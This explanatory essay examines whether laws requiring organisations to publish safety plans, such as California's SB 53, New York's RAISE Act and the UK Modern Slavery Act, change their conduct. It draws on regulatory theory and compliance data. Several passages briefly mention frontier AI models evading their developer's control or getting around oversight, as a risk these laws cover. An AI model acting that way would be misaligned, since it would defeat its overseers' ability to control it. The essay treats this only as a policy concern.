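# Do laws that make organisations publish safety plans, but leave the content to them, change what they do?

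## What the laws require and what they leave to the organisation

A publication mandate is a law that requires an organisation to make a plan or statement public. Legislatures have passed such laws on modern slavery, tax, pollution and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Many of these laws require a company to publish its plan for handling a risk, and sometimes to follow it, but let the company decide what the plan contains.

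California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a document on how they manage catastrophic risk and then to keep to it. A developer can promise to run a demanding test before every release or only to consider testing, and its legal duty is to do whichever it promised.

A safety plan is any published document on how an organisation will manage a risk, whatever its name in the statute. SB 53, for example, uses the term "frontier AI framework". A plan matters to the public only to the extent that it affects substantive practice, meaning the actual tests, safeguards, staffing and decisions that affect the risk, rather than text about them. Whether laws requiring organisations to publish such plans affect substantive practice is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how much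 the law specifies in advance.

### Four degrees of prescription

Publication mandates differ widely in their prescribed content, which is what the law requires a plan to contain. The lightest ones require publication and almost nothing else. Under section 54 of the United Kingdom's *Modern Slavery Act 2015*, commercial organisations above a certain size must prepare a slavery and human trafficking statement every financial year. The threshold is a turnover of £36 million, according to *The Next Phase Of ESG Reporting*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq. The statement must either describe the steps the organisation has taken to keep slavery out of its business and supply chains or declare that it has taken none. The Act lists six subjects that the statement may cover, including due diligence, staff training and the parts of the business at risk, but does not require any of them.

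Section 54 of the *Modern Slavery Act 2015* requires a company's board to approve its annual statement, a director to sign it, and the company to link to it prominently from its homepage. According to the government's explanatory notes, the section does not require any particular action beyond preparing the statement, so a company can comply with one honest sentence admitting that it did nothing. If it publishes no statement, the Secretary of State can ask a court to order it to comply, and the section provides no other sanction.

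Some laws go further and list the topics an organisation must cover, but let it decide what to write about each. SB 53 works this way, and British law may soon do so too. The Immigration and Asylum Bill contains a schedule on what slavery statements must cover, and it went from the Commons to the Lords on 18 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). Mondaq's *Modern Slavery Act*, a commentary from July 2026, describes the model as "comply or explain". A company could still have no training programme or no due diligence, but it would have to say so and give its reasons.

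Lawmakers can also require specific elements within each topic. A law on AI testing might require a developer to name its tests, state the result that would stop a release, and hire an outsider to check the work. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tends toward this approach, as does an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires outside evaluation.

Fixed technical standards leave organisations the least discretion. A building code specifies what a structure must withstand, regardless of how strong the builder thinks it should be.

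Scholars use the term "management-based regulation" for rules that require firms to analyse a risk and plan for it but do not prescribe the method or the result. SB 53 fits this definition, but Section 54 does not, because a company may lawfully report that it has done no such analysis.

### What SB 53 requires

The Act, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers very few companies. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework, but other frontier developers still have to publish basic facts about their models.

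The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes biased decisions and lost jobs, however many people they affect.

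The Act's core provision, codified as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Section 54 of the British act requires only the equivalent of "write" and "publish". Because the Act also requires a developer to implement and comply with its framework, a court can enforce the developer's own commitments against it.

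The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. The right-hand column below sets out what the statute leaves open under each.

| Topic | What the framework must describe | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | How it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice | Which standards, and how closely to follow them |
| Thresholds | How it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify potentially catastrophic capabilities | Where each threshold lies and which tests measure it |
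| Mitigations | How it applies safeguards in light of those assessments | Which safeguards, and how strong |
| Deployment decisions | How it reviews the assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Who decides, and what finding would stop a release |
| Third parties | How it uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards | Whom to use, with what access, or whether to use anyone |
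| Updates | How it revises the framework, and when a modified model calls for new disclosures | The criteria for both |
| Security | How it protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model | The level of protection |
| Incidents | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Its methods of detection and response |
| Internal governance | How it makes sure that people carry out these processes | Structure, staffing and authority |
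| Internal use | How it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight | What to assess, and what limits to set |

This wording lets developers choose their own thresholds, the levels of ability at which they begin to treat a model as dangerous and apply stronger safeguards. One company might write that a model crosses its threshold when novices using the model complete a published share of the steps towards making a pathogen in a controlled trial. Another might write that a committee of senior staff will judge whether the model gives "significant" help. Both would have described an approach, and the topic list doesn't rank one above the other. The statute adds only that a developer's thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". It does not set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. It also does not oblige a developer to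 hold back a model that crosses the developer's own threshold, unless the developer has promised to do so in its framework.

SB 53 defines the catastrophic harm that safety plans must address, so a company cannot choose a definition that suits it. The law also sets the topics a plan must cover, but leaves the substance to the developer. A developer that left out internal use of its models altogether would be in breach. It is harder to tell whether two sentences of boilerplate (standard wording that would fit almost any organisation) on the subject would also be a breach, because the penalty clause refers to a "compliant document" without defining how full such a document has to be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, still lists the necessary level of detail among the choices California has to make.

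Each large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act sets no standard for the justification and does not require anyone to approve the change, so a company may loosen a commitment and explain why up to 30 days later. Outsiders can at least see that the commitment has changed, which they could not count on when publication was voluntary.

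By the time it releases a new frontier model, a developer also publishes a second document, a transparency report, with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework. All this may go in a system card, the report AI developers already publish on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A reader could hope to use this information to check whether a company follows its framework, although the law requires only summaries and the company writes them.

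Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised annual summaries of incidents, and the Attorney General will do the same for whistleblower reports (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026).

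Developers may also redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

The Act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that sincerely and reasonably said its safeguards would hold has not broken this rule if they fail.

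A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. For the smallest company that counts as "large", $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, though one course of conduct might involve several violations. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents have separate protection against retaliation if they report violations or serious dangers, and they can sue over retaliation themselves. The Act does not require any official to read, grade or approve a framework.

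### New York's RAISE Act

New York has copied most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. She complained in an accompanying memorandum that the bill's broad obligations lacked "adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3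 million instead of $30 million.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers the same ten topics as California's law in nearly the same words. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while a California framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. A court might read the New York wording as requiring more than generalities, though no court has yet considered the question.

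The larger difference is that New York creates an office within its Department of Financial Services, charges the large developers for its costs, and gives it power to write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. New York could therefore move from a list of topics towards required elements without a new statute. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the office must approve any departure from the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries. But RAISE lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections.

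Both laws face federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine approaches to frontier AI by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### Why California chose disclosure

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It was carried by State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. The bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, set requirements that applied before training. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Developers would have had to submit their safety plans to the Attorney General, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control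 caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied stringent standards to a large system's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any rules should be based on evidence about where the technology was heading and should be able to keep pace with it.

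The objection to size thresholds in Newsom's veto message cannot by itself explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 also selects models by the computing power used to train them, then narrows the field further by revenue. When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe consequences. CSIS points to industry pushback against SB 1047, especially its shutdown requirement, and observes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did.

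After the veto, Newsom asked the academic and policy leaders Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to head a working group on frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the group's final report, was published in June 2025. It starts from the "evidence dilemma", a term taken from an earlier international scientific report. Lawmakers who act early on thin evidence may pass useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI abilities may advance suddenly and leave them too late to prevent harm. The group proposed starting with laws that produce evidence, by making companies disclose what they know, protecting employees who speak up and collecting reports of incidents.

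Bommasani and colleagues judged the methods for testing AI models to be "nascent and ad hoc", so a legislature that wrote today's tests into law could end up enforcing bad ones. Companies also know their own systems best, which is a reason to let them design the safeguards. But there are historical reasons not to rely on companies' word alone. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research into their products, and energy companies documented the risks of climate change internally while misrepresenting them in public. The group was careful not to accuse AI developers of the same motives, but concluded that outsiders have to check an industry's account of its own risks, hence the phrase "trust but verify".

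The group did not oppose firmer rules in general. It cited building codes and seat belts as cases where scientists had confirmed or widely suspected harms, and regulation had supported both innovation and public trust. It also wanted disclosure to follow "clear standards developed by policymakers", and it considered third-party evaluation one of the main means of verification.

SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say, though it does require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. CSIS notes that in July 2025 lawmakers added a duty to retain an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote, so developers need only disclose how far they used one. The legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the Act's findings, but it standardised only the topics developers must cover, so anyone comparing two developers' thresholds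 has to work from whatever each chose to write.

### Three levels of success

People who disagree about whether such laws work often mean different things by "work". The Modern Slavery PEC's *Effectiveness of Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act* (2021) separates three questions: whether organisations comply with the law's express requirements, whether corporate behaviour changes, and whether the harm itself becomes less common. New, Smit and colleagues carried out the study for this British research centre, drawing on researchers at the University of Oxford and the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL). They found that compliance with even the express requirements of section 54 was limited.

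A company can adopt the documents and offices that a law requires without changing its underlying work, which researchers call symbolic compliance. It can also change its conduct without reducing harm, if the new tests and safeguards are the wrong ones.

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the letter of the Act covers some conduct as well as publication. Yet a company could follow its framework without changing anything, if the framework merely describes what it was already doing. This is a real possibility, because the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the bill as a way to codify those commitments. Preventing a company from abandoning its existing precautions under commercial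 pressure would still be a real effect, but an observer would see no change.

A law therefore changes conduct only if the organisation acts differently from how it would have acted without the law. Researchers often estimate this difference with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in organisations under a law with the change in similar organisations outside it. The method works well for British companies just above and below a turnover threshold, but badly for frontier AI, because SB 53 covers only a handful of developers and the others differ from them in size and resources.

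Harm is even harder to measure. Perpetrators hide slavery in supply chains, so a fall in reported cases may mean only that fewer people are looking for it. A catastrophe as SB 53 defines it would be hard to miss, but it should also be very rare, so a few years without one would be weak evidence that the law had prevented anything.

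## How a duty to publish a plan could change conduct, and how it could fail to

A safety plan reduces a risk only if someone acts differently because of it. That person could be a manager who learns something while writing the plan, a prosecutor who enforces it, an outsider who reads it or an employee who cites it in an argument. Each can act only under certain conditions, and a law may create those conditions for one but not the others.

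### Four routes from text to action

Having to write a plan may lead managers to discover risks and cheap ways of reducing them. To describe how a factory prevents chemical leaks, somebody has to find out where leaks could start. Even a profit-seeking company may not look for savings on its own, because searching costs money, as Coglianese and Lazer (2003) point out in *Management-Based Regulation*. In their example, a company sees a 10 percent chance that a study will uncover a saving of $1 million and a 90 percent chance that it will uncover nothing worthwhile. The company will therefore pay no more than $100,000 for the study, even if the saving exists. A law that requires the company to study the problem anyway may uncover changes that benefit both the company and the public. Managers may also never have considered the risk until they had to write about it.

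Writing a plan can lead a company to cheap fixes only if such fixes exist, the company has not already found them, and the people writing the plan study the operation. A company can instead have its lawyers write the plan without talking to an engineer. Cheap fixes also run out. Coglianese reports in *When Management-Based Regulation Goes Global*, published in The Regulatory Review, that in some American states the extra cuts in toxic pollution that followed planning laws tapered off after about six years. The major AI developers already had frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so they may have made the easiest discoveries by then.

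A written promise can also become legally enforceable, as it does under SB 53. This gives a developer a reason to run a test it promised only if it expects skipping the test to cost more than running it. For the developer to be penalised, the promise has to be definite enough to break, and a promise to "consider" testing hardly is. Someone has to notice that the test was skipped, which may leave no trace outside the company, and the Attorney General has to sue and win.

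Some planning laws deliberately do not require companies to carry out their plans. One is a Massachusetts law that makes large users of toxic chemicals write plans for using less of them. Coglianese attributes this design to faith in the power of planning. Legislators want companies to set ambitious goals, and a company that faces punishment for missing a goal has a reason to set a lower one.

Publication lets outsiders compare companies and embarrass those with weak plans. This works only if the plans cover similar topics and their readers know enough to tell a strong safeguard from a weak one. Someone the company cares about then has to act on the comparison, such as a customer who buys elsewhere, a recruit who turns down a job or a legislator who proposes a stricter law. Massachusetts gave up most of this pressure by keeping companies' plans from the public as proprietary. Even where readers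 do press a company, it may improve its plan without improving its practice, unless they can check whether it does what the plan says.

Lastly, employees gain a document they can cite in internal disputes. If a safety researcher wants to delay a release until a test is complete, and a binding framework requires that test, the researcher can argue that skipping it would be illegal as well as unwise. A manager then has to consider that somebody may report it. This works only if the clause is specific enough to settle the argument and the researcher has enough standing to be heard and enough protection to risk a quarrel. Colleagues may not welcome the law, though. In an ethnographic study of safety practices at several sites, Silbey and a co-author found that people saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and the continuity of their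 dealings with it.

Vague wording weakens some of these routes more than others. Managers may learn a great deal from an analysis even if they then summarise it in vague terms, but a court, a journalist or a worried employee has only the published summary to go on.

### When planning rules suit a problem

A regulator can intervene when a company plans, when it acts or when the results appear. A rule about action might tell a factory which filter to fit, and a rule about results might limit what its chimney emits. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the government can prescribe equipment effectively only if companies are similar and their technology changes little, since a filter that suits one plant may not suit a different one. To limit results, it must be able to measure them at a reasonable cost. Where neither condition holds, they see the strongest case for management-based regulation, which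 requires companies to make their own plans, because companies know their operations better than inspectors do.

Food safety is one of their cases. Inspectors cannot detect bacteria by looking at and smelling carcasses, and some meat has to leave the plant before laboratory results arrive. Plants also vary too much for one set of instructions to suit them all. American regulators therefore told processors to identify the points where contamination can be controlled, set their own limit at each, monitor it and correct any failure.

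Frontier AI meets both conditions, though not quite in the way the food industry does. Only a handful of companies count as large developers, but their methods change quickly, and the condition Coglianese and Lazer describe covers change over time as well as differences between companies. Results are also hard to measure, because nobody can observe how close a developer came to a catastrophe that did not happen.

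Whether a law needs to make a company plan, carry out its plan, or both depends on the company's incentives before and after planning. Let K be the cost of planning and M the company's net gain from carrying out the plan, which may be negative. The company learns M only by planning, and beforehand it expects E(M). Without a legal duty, it plans if E(M) is greater than K, and it carries out the plan if M is greater than zero. These two conditions give four cases.

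| Before planning | After planning | What the law has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| E(M) is above K | M is above zero | Nothing, since the company plans and acts anyway |
| E(M) is below K | M is above zero | Planning |
| E(M) is above K | M is below zero | Carrying out the plan |
| E(M) is below K | M is below zero | Both |

The Massachusetts law relies on companies wanting to make the changes that save money once they have studied their use of chemicals. Coglianese and Lazer think that companies most commonly, though, probably lack enough reason of their own either to make a plan or to carry it out. SB 53 is written for that case, since it enforces both steps.

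A law that makes companies carry out their plans without requiring them to plan can discourage planning. Suppose the study that gives the company a 10 percent chance of finding a $1 million saving also has a 10 percent chance of uncovering a measure that would benefit only the public. If the regulator would force the company to adopt that measure at a cost of $2 million, the study's expected value falls from a gain of $100,000 to a loss of $100,000. The company would then prefer not to do the study, and a company that had already done one would have a reason to hide what it found. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to carry out plans needs, at a minimum, some planning requirements that open the company's reasoning to inspection.

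Planning rules are favoured where plants differ and results are hard to measure, but these conditions also make weak plans hard to detect. An inspector can't easily compare one plant's plan with another's to find missing steps, or judge a plan by its results. A company with a thin plan can say that its circumstances are unusual, and an inspector who knows less than the company will struggle to contradict it. The company also has little to gain from listing hazards that inspectors would not spot on their own, particularly if those hazards are expensive to fix. Regulators let the company write the plan because it knows more than they do, but that knowledge also allows it to leave things out. Discussing the Paris climate agreement, under which countries write their own plans, Coglianese likewise argued that the conditions that lead regulators to choose this approach make it hard to ensure sincere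 planning or robust follow-through.

Coglianese and Lazer's solution is a capable regulator with enough staff to examine the data behind a plan, judge whether the plan follows from the data, and check that the company carries it out. In their account, the underfunded American food regulator reviewed fish processors' plans only after they took effect, while its better-funded Canadian counterpart approved them beforehand. They expect advance approval to be unaffordable where there are many sites. SB 53 covers so few companies that California could probably afford to have experts read every framework closely, but the Act does not require anyone to do so.

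### Why plans may stay on paper

Several scholars expect written plans to leave the work largely unchanged, for different reasons. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguish an organisation's formal structure (its offices, programmes and written policies) from its daily work. They argue that many organisations adopt formal structures because the law, the professions and public opinion treat them as things a proper organisation has, rather than to coordinate work, as the usual theory held. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work.

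General rules often fit particular jobs badly, so an organisation that held its staff strictly to its written policies would lose efficiency, and one that checked closely would record where its work departed from those policies. Organisations therefore let their work diverge from their policies, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers delegate the work to professionals, state goals vaguely, avoid collecting data on results and inspect only as a formality. Hospitals, for example, define their task as treating patients rather than curing them. Decoupling does not require anyone to lie, because staff and outsiders assume that everyone is acting in good faith and overlook discrepancies.

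Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where outsiders find the product hard to judge. A school's output, for example, is much harder to discredit than a car, which customers can inspect. They put research and development units in the same class as schools, and an AI developer's safety team has much in common with such a unit. Their paper offers theory and illustrations rather than measurements, but it makes the testable prediction that organisations in one industry should have similar formal structures and quite varied practices. If that is right, someone who reads similar frameworks from five companies learns little about whether the companies work in similar ways.

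The sociologist Lauren Edelman extended this thinking to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). She used a survey of 346 American organisations to study how they responded to civil rights law, which prohibited discrimination in employment but was vague about what employers had to do. Many employers created equal-opportunity offices and rules as visible signs of compliance. Edelman argued that when a law is ambiguous, emphasises procedure and is weakly enforced, organisations have wide latitude to decide what compliance means. In later work she added that judges may come to accept these offices and procedures as proof of compliance without asking whether they work.

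The same process could happen under SB 53, because the law does not say how detailed a framework must be and refers developers to "industry best practice", which they largely create themselves. The first few frameworks could therefore set the standard by which a court judges later ones. Symbolic compliance can still have real effects. For example, a company that appoints a safety officer for appearances may get one who takes the job seriously and quotes the framework at meetings.

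In Edelman's account, organisations can drift into symbolic compliance without anyone intending it. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) emphasises deliberate calculation more. American law reduces or removes a company's liability for misconduct if the company had an "effective" internal compliance system, such as a conduct code with training and monitoring. Krawiec found little evidence that these systems deter misconduct. She argues that companies can easily imitate the outward signs of an effective system, and that courts have trouble telling the difference, especially after the event. Some companies will adopt an imitation because breaking the law is profitable, and others because their managers gain from the misconduct while the company bears most of the losses.

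Krawiec does not think most managers are insincere. She worries that the law rewards sincere and insincere companies alike, and that even a company with a sound culture has to keep spending more on compliance to protect itself. SB 53 offers developers no comparable discount for having a framework, so they have less incentive to imitate a good one. But a good framework is as easy to imitate as a good compliance programme, and a regulator who sees only documents will struggle to tell an imitation from a genuine one.

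A company may also follow its plan and still fail, because the plan could never have worked. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents". He began studying them after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. In the Alaskan port of Valdez, where the Trans-Alaska pipeline ends, he found a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry had its own plans, which *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* describes. Under these plans, of 4,000 barrels of spilled oil, 400 would weather or evaporate, skimmers would collect 1,000, another 1,000 would disperse, and 1,600 would reach the shore, where crews would recover 1,500. Only 100 barrels, or 2.5 percent, would be neither treated nor recovered.

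None of these figures came from experience with real spills. Clarke writes that no response on open water had ever recovered even 20 percent of the oil. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in fairly enclosed waters, where a clean-up can succeed, and applied them almost unchanged to large ones. Government officials approved the plans without demanding realistic tests of the equipment. The precision of the numbers made them reassuring. In Clarke's view, such documents are meant to reassure, by convincing audiences that experts have a dangerous system under control.

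It isn't clear whether such documents are merely useless or harmful. Guillén (2001), reviewing Clarke's book *Mission Improbable*, found that Clarke wavered between the two. In some passages the organisations seem to carry on exactly as before, while in others belief in the plan makes them less vigilant and less inclined to learn. Guillén suspected that the second account was right. He also noted that Clarke did not dismiss planning in general and described several disasters in which realistic plans had reduced the damage.

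The distinction matters for AI because SB 53 requires developers to plan for events that nobody has managed before, such as a highly capable model escaping its developer's control. Clarke's work suggests that if a developer has borrowed its procedure from ordinary computer security, a sceptical reader could ask whether anyone has tested it against a model that resists. Reports written after an accident need similar scrutiny. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that "lessons learned" reports often serve to prove that some authority has done something about a disaster, and are generally not about its real causes and solutions.

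### When companies keep their promises

These theories explain how organisations can fail to keep their promises, but not how often this happens. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested when industrial facilities' symbolic commitments to regulate themselves led to better compliance and outcomes. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of American facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act.

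Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through, which makes it less likely that self-written plans will reform the worst companies.

The finding about threats does not show that penalties are useless or harmful, because a facility that volunteers when nobody is threatening it may have cared more about compliance from the start. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on companies' sense of obligation but cannot replace enforcement that deters. The effect of heavy surveillance is easier to interpret, since a company that expects an inspector has an obvious reason to do what it said. People other than officials can also do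 the watching. Short told Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs".

SB 53 only partly resembles the more promising situation in the study. The major developers first published frameworks voluntarily, but the Act has since added an explicit threat of penalties and fairly little routine surveillance. Outsiders could do some of the monitoring, but they can observe less than an air-pollution inspector, who can measure what comes out of a chimney. A researcher outside an AI company may not even know that a dangerous model exists.

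### What a broken promise costs

A small model makes the enforcement problem easier to see. It is illustrative, and its figures are not estimates for any real company. Suppose that a company follows a clause in its plan if

pF + R ≥ C

where p is the chance of a penalty if it breaks the clause, F is the fine, R is the reputational loss it expects from breaking the clause, and C is the cost of following it. Let p be 0.5, let F be $1 million, the maximum for one violation under SB 53, and let C be $20 million, perhaps because the clause would delay a profitable release. The expected fine is then $0.5 million. The company will follow the clause only if it expects to lose at least $19.5 million in reputation by breaking it.

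More vigorous prosecution would barely change this, because R would have to reach $19 million even if a penalty were certain. A higher fine would make more difference. Under New York's original RAISE Act, R would have had to reach $15 million at the $10 million maximum for a first violation, and $5 million at the $30 million maximum for later violations. If a court treated the skipped test as 40 separate violations, each with a $1 million fine, the expected penalty alone would reach $20 million.

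At California's level of fines, whether a company keeps an expensive promise depends mostly on the risk to its reputation, which suffers only if people find out about a breach. If outsiders have a 10 percent chance of discovering the breach, discovery would have to cost the company $195 million to produce an expected loss of $19.5 million. Surveillance makes both discovery and a penalty more likely, which may partly explain why it predicted follow-through in Short and Toffel's data.

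Real companies don't always fit this model. Some managers will follow a clause because it is the law or because they believe in it, and the fine will hardly matter to them. Others may have bonuses that depend on an early release, and will skip a test even when skipping it would hurt the company as a whole. The model also doesn't cover fixes that save a company at least as much as they cost, since it needs no penalty to make those.

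### What a company chooses to promise

So far the clause has been taken as given, but under SB 53 the company writes it and can choose whether to include it. Let G be the gain from including it, in sales, recruitment or goodwill. Once the clause is in the plan, the company will either follow it, at a cost of C, or break it, at an expected cost of pF + R, whichever is cheaper. It will therefore include the clause only if G is at least as large as the smaller of those two costs.

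Suppose that following the clause still costs $20 million and that R is $5 million. If no law backs the plan, breaking the promise costs only R, so a company that gains $5.2 million from the promise profits by making it and then breaking it. Under SB 53, breaking it costs $5.5 million, so the company leaves the clause out. It still includes clauses that describe what it already does, which cost almost nothing to follow, and clauses too vague to break. Making plans binding can therefore lead companies to promise less, and some AI companies have published thinner documents for legal purposes than they had written voluntarily.

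The fine alone should not lead companies to remove many promises from their plans, because an expected $0.5 million is too little to change many decisions about whether to make a promise or keep an expensive one. Companies would remove more if an official finding of illegality embarrassed them far more than breaking a voluntary pledge. If that raised R from $5 million to $15 million, a company would drop every promise that would cost $20 million to keep and was worth less than $15.5 million to it. Lawyers may add to the effect by advising against any commitment whose future cost is uncertain.

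Very large fines would not solve this. If F were $100 million and p still 0.5, the company would keep any promise that cost $20 million to fulfil, but it would make such a promise only if doing so brought in at least $20 million. Readers could rely on every clause in the plan, but very few of those clauses might cost the company anything.

When a company deletes a promise it would certainly have broken, the public loses nothing and the plan becomes more honest. The public does lose if the company would have tried to keep the promise. For example, a developer might intend to run a difficult test but not know whether it will be feasible in a year. If the developer leaves the test out of the plan, its engineers no longer have the test as a goal, and its employees have no written commitment to cite.

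Customers, staff or insurers could reverse the effect if they rewarded specific promises. For example, an insurer might offer the developer a $25 million discount for committing to a named test that costs $20 million, and withdraw the discount if the developer skips the test. The developer would then gain by making the promise, and would lose more by breaking it than it would save. A binding law may therefore lead companies to promise more, because a customer or insurer has better reason to pay for a commitment that the company cannot quietly abandon. The reward has to depend on the particular test and on proof that the developer ran it, because a buyer who asks only whether a developer has a framework gives it no reason to include costly commitments.

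## Modern slavery statements and tax strategies in the United Kingdom

The *Modern Slavery Act 2015* requires large organisations to publish a slavery statement every year, and the *Finance Act 2016* requires large businesses to publish their tax strategy, but both leave the substance open. Unlike SB 53, neither duty requires a company to do what its document describes, so the British evidence is more about publication and public pressure than about enforceable promises.

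The tax law provides a much better test than the slavery law. A listed company's accounts show how much tax it paid, so researchers can compare what it wrote about tax with what it did. Nobody can count the forced labourers in a company's supply chain, and most research on slavery statements examines only the text.

### What companies write about slavery

Section 54, the slavery provision, suggests six topics for a statement but requires none of them. According to the Modern Slavery PEC, lawmakers intended the statements to help consumers and civil society groups hold big businesses to account. The government expected many businesses to cover the six topics voluntarily, which would make their statements easier to compare. It left monitoring to civil society groups, which lacked the resources to do it continuously.

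One of those groups, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, kept the only public repository of statements and assessed more than 16,000 over five years. Its *UK Modern Slavery Act* (2021) reported that 40% of companies persistently failed to comply and that none had received an injunction or an administrative penalty for failing to report. Linklaters still knew of no case in which the government had used its power to seek an injunction when it last updated its *ESG Quick Guide UK Modern Slavery Act 2015 modern slavery statements* in July 2026.

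Forty percent is a high failure rate for a duty that a company can meet with one honest sentence, a director's signature and a link on its homepage. In the earlier model, the expected fine was zero, so a company that ignored the law risked only its reputation. The rate also depends on which companies a researcher counts. Pinnington, Benstead and Meehan (2022), in *Transparency in Supply Chains (TISC)*, cite one study in which 43 companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large listed companies, had published nothing. They cite another in which fashion companies were even less likely to publish, and 40 percent of those that did broke some requirement.

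Pinnington and colleagues also graded what the statements said. They looked for statements from 130 suppliers to the British central government and readily found 95, though some of the other suppliers may have had one on a parent company's website. Two researchers divided the 95 between them and compared each statement with a framework from the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of businesses and non-governmental organisations. The framework splits the six suggested topics into 42 criteria and has three levels for each topic. Level 1 means basic conformity with government guidance. To reach a higher level, a company has to describe past and planned actions that amount to a genuine attempt to understand and manage the risk.

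| Topic | Level 1 or better | Level 2 or better |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and supply chains | 86% | 6% |
| Policies | 94% | 3% |
| Risk assessment | 44% | 3% |
| Due diligence | 64% | 2% |
| Measures of effectiveness | 33% | 0% |
| Training | 65% | 3% |

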